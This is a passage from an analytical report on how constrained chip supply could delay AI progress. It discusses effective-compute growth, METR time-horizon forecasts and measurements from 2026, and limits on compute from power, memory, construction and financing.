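With compute growing 4.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold a year, effective compute (the product of the two) grows 13.5-fold a year, so a 1,000-fold increase takes 2.7 years. If compute growth falls to 2-fold a year and efficiency growth is unaffected, the same increase takes 3.9 years. If efficiency growth also falls to 2-fold, it takes 5.0 years. The same cut in chip supply therefore causes a delay of 14 months if efficiency growth doesn't depend on compute, or 28 months if it does.

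There are good reasons to expect a slower supply of chips to slow efficiency improvements too. Labs need chips to test new methods, and Cunningham and colleagues note that efficiency has so far improved alongside constant growth in compute. Some of the measured progress also comes from methods that improve efficiency more in larger runs. If training runs grew only 2-fold a year, Gundlach and colleagues' frontier rate of 2.5-fold would fall to about 2-fold even if researchers discovered as much. However, judging by Barnett's catalogue, researchers could have found many past methods with few chips, and better research judgement could make up for some missing experiments.

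The next table adds an extreme case, in which efficiency growth slows by the same proportion as compute growth. Efficiency that had grown 3-fold a year would then grow about 1.7-fold a year.

| Efficiency growth today | Compute grows 4.5-fold | Compute grows 2-fold, efficiency unaffected | Compute grows 2-fold, efficiency slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.6 years | 6.3 years | 7.9 years |
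| 3-fold | 2.7 years | 3.9 years | 5.8 years |
| 10-fold | 1.8 years | 2.3 years | 3.9 years |

If efficiency doesn't depend on compute, a high estimate of its growth implies that chips matter little. At 10-fold a year, slower chip growth delays progress by only six months. But if efficiency depends fully on compute, the wait is 2.2 times as long whichever estimate is right. Better estimates of past efficiency growth therefore wouldn't settle how much chips matter.

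The delay also depends on whether the shortage is temporary or slows growth every year. If a lab lost half its compute once, and both growth rates then returned to 4.5-fold and 3-fold, it would reach each level of effective compute about three months late. Nvidia's August forecast implied sales about 15 percent below what customers wanted, and a one-time shortfall of that size in a lab's compute would delay it by about three weeks. If compute growth fell 15 percent short every year, from 4.5-fold to 3.8-fold, the thousandfold increase would arrive about two months late. Only a much larger and lasting drop in growth would delay progress by years.

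A thousandfold increase in effective compute might greatly improve one skill and only slightly improve another, so forecasting what models can do requires measuring their abilities.

### A forecast of AI time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues used the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time humans needed. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the agent's estimated chance of success is 50 percent.

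A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster, so the horizon isn't the length of time an agent can work alone. An agent's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

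The forecast rests on two assumptions. The first is that the time horizon, Y, depends on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency, A, multiplied by training compute, C. The second is that A improves through experiments, so its growth depends on experimental compute, E:

growth of Y = s × (growth of C + r × growth of E)

Here s is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1 percent more effective compute, and r is the percentage rise in efficiency that eventually follows from 1 percent more experimental compute. If a lab splits its compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, C and E grow at the same rate, and the time horizon's growth is proportional to theirs. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. (Since growth compounds, half of 3.3-fold a year is 1.8-fold, because 1.8 × 1.8 is about 3.3.)

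To test whether s is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were trained in nearly the same way, so compute explains most of the difference between them. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in time horizons within the families, and 95 percent after an adjustment for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Whitfill and colleagues call this limited evidence. The Qwen horizons came from other benchmarks instead of METR's tasks.

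The paper based its estimate of future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Models reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth has slowed.

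Some assumptions change the estimated delays much more than others. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth cut the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50. They assumed OpenAI's staff was growing 1.6-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite two- to threefold staff growth at frontier labs, which would reduce the slowdown further if labs kept hiring at that rate while their compute grew slowly. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed that extra compute helps less as models grow, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

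The assumption that research depends only on compute matters more. Time horizons and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, but lab staff and spending also rose, so we can't tell from these trends which of them caused the improvement. In their separate study of labour and compute, Whitfill and Wu couldn't establish how easily one replaces the other.

The forecast also excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up their own improvement without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close this was in September 2026. In their model, it would happen once a one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimated the actual effect at 9 percent and rising. If it reaches 15 percent before 2028, the forecast delays would no longer apply.

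### The forecast and the measurements of 2026

Measurements from 2026 show models improving faster than the trend used as the baseline for the projected delays. They can't show whether slower compute growth delays progress, because the assumed slowdown begins around 2028.

Whitfill and colleagues started from a time horizon that doubled every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January update with more tasks, found the same rate since 2019 overall, but a doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes. That month Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours by early March, as Cotra acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), although the 95 percent confidence interval ran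 from 5 to 66 hours.

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The trend that reaches one month in 2029 put a one-week horizon between late 2027 and late 2028, so models got there roughly one to two years early. The version of the forecast in which extra compute helps less and less was even further off, because it put a one-week horizon seven years later than the trend did.

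This is also a problem for the claim that time horizons grow in proportion to compute. In the paper's data, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, so compute should also have grown about tenfold a year, but OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year through 2025. For the paper's formula to explain the difference, efficiency would have to grow about 40-fold a year.

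More likely, something else made models better at this kind of task. Labs have used a lot of reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and most of METR's tasks are of that kind. AI agents may also have sped up the research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI might have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

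Some of the apparent acceleration may come from how time horizons are measured. METR warned in May that its task suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In the January suite, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others take. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. A model could therefore need much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

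This may exaggerate growth between 2023 and early 2025, when models passed through that range. It can't explain the growth in 2026, because the leading models were already far above that range. METR also added much longer tasks in November. The rise from 320 minutes to about 40 hours in a year is still a doubling roughly every four months, though the two estimates come from different sets of tasks.

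The same update included tasks that a program can't score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If research comes to depend mostly on such judgement, AI will be less help to a lab that lacks chips than its rapid improvement on checkable tasks suggests.

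### What could limit compute growth next

The leading labs can expand their compute faster than the chip industry grows for only a few more years. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together have a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the total supply.

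Sustaining fourfold annual growth beyond that point would require the industry to more than double its investment every year, even though chips keep getting cheaper for their speed. Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Progress would continue without that speedup, because constant spending would still add chips each year and labs could train new models on the chips they had.

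Memory limits how much work installed chips can do. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's newest Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second with a large open model if each request was 8,000 tokens long. The estimate fell to 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens, which are typical of long agent tasks.

The same analysis forecast that inference capacity would grow 3.4-fold a year and estimated growth in demand for tokens at about tenfold. The later measurement of 4.6-fold growth for agent work is higher than that forecast but less than half the growth in demand. These demand figures are rough because they mix small and large models. If the gap is real, competition for chips inside the labs will get worse even while their total compute grows quickly.

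Electricity and construction may limit the growth of AI computing sooner than chip production does. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) studied 500 systems built since 2019 and found that computing performance doubled every nine months, while power needs and hardware costs doubled every year. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed 300 megawatts of power and $7 billion of hardware. After five more doublings, a single system in 2030 would need nearly 10 gigawatts and more than $220 billion of hardware.

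A site of that size needs a power connection, permits and equipment that a developer may have to arrange years ahead. Whitfill and colleagues cite an argument by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho that lengthening lead times will themselves slow compute growth. If a lab plans to quadruple its compute in a year but every new site opens three months late, it will have 29 percent less compute than planned at any given date. A constant delay keeps the lab three months behind without changing its growth rate, but growth slows if each new generation of sites takes longer to build than the last.

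Money seems less likely to run out in the near future. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) examined how Anthropic paid for a building programme announced in November 2025, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Investors lent nearly $50 billion, much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

The larger part, $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's accelerators. A separate company borrows the money, owns the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, lenders can recover money from the machines, and Broadcom, which supplies them, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charged 5.75 percent on most of this protected debt and 8.5 percent on the unprotected $4.5 billion. Lenders also provided $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of computing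 capacity, and Google promised support if the company renting the buildings failed to pay.

This shows that a fast-growing lab can get far more compute than it could pay for in cash, but it is weaker evidence that labs could raise the much larger sums needed for further growth. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the price of Anthropic's first gigawatt, that would cost close to $700 billion, and it is doubtful that a few suppliers could guarantee the same share of that sum. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also reported in June that investment by five of the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The labs' income helps, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August (Epoch AI, 2026). But lenders could quickly become cautious if that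 growth slowed.

### Whether chips have delayed a frontier model

It is hard to show that a chip shortage has delayed any particular frontier release. Brockman and Friar's complaints about compute concerned features, research and dropped projects, not a late flagship model. The best-documented pause of 2026, OpenAI's two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its newest models, happened for security reasons while the chips were available.

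The lack of a clear case in which a chip shortage delayed a model is only weak evidence that shortages caused no delays. A lab chooses the size of a training run to fit the chips it expects to have, so a shortage may lead to a smaller model released on time. A lab may also cancel experiments whose results would have improved its next model, and nobody outside the lab would notice. To prove that a shortage caused a delay, outsiders would need the lab's original schedule, the number of chips it had planned to use and the date they arrived, which labs don't publish.

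The rapid progress of 2026 is better evidence against a severe slowdown. If the shortage had badly held back frontier research, growth in time horizons should have slowed sharply. METR's estimate of the doubling time did lengthen, from 89 days in the January update to 3.6 months in November, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks, and both imply growth roughly twice as fast as the trend since 2019. Models might have improved faster still with more chips, but chips alone don't easily explain the pace, because time horizons have grown faster than that trend since 2024 without a matching rise in compute growth.

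However, the leading labs' supply of chips grew quickly in 2026, even though they wanted more than they could get. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Higher rental prices mean that compute grew somewhat less than spending. Even so, these labs' experience shows little about what would happen if compute only doubled each year.

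Any effect may also take time to appear, since labs' 2026 models probably depended largely on chips secured before the shortage was at its worst. Missing out on experiments that year would mainly hold back the models of 2027.
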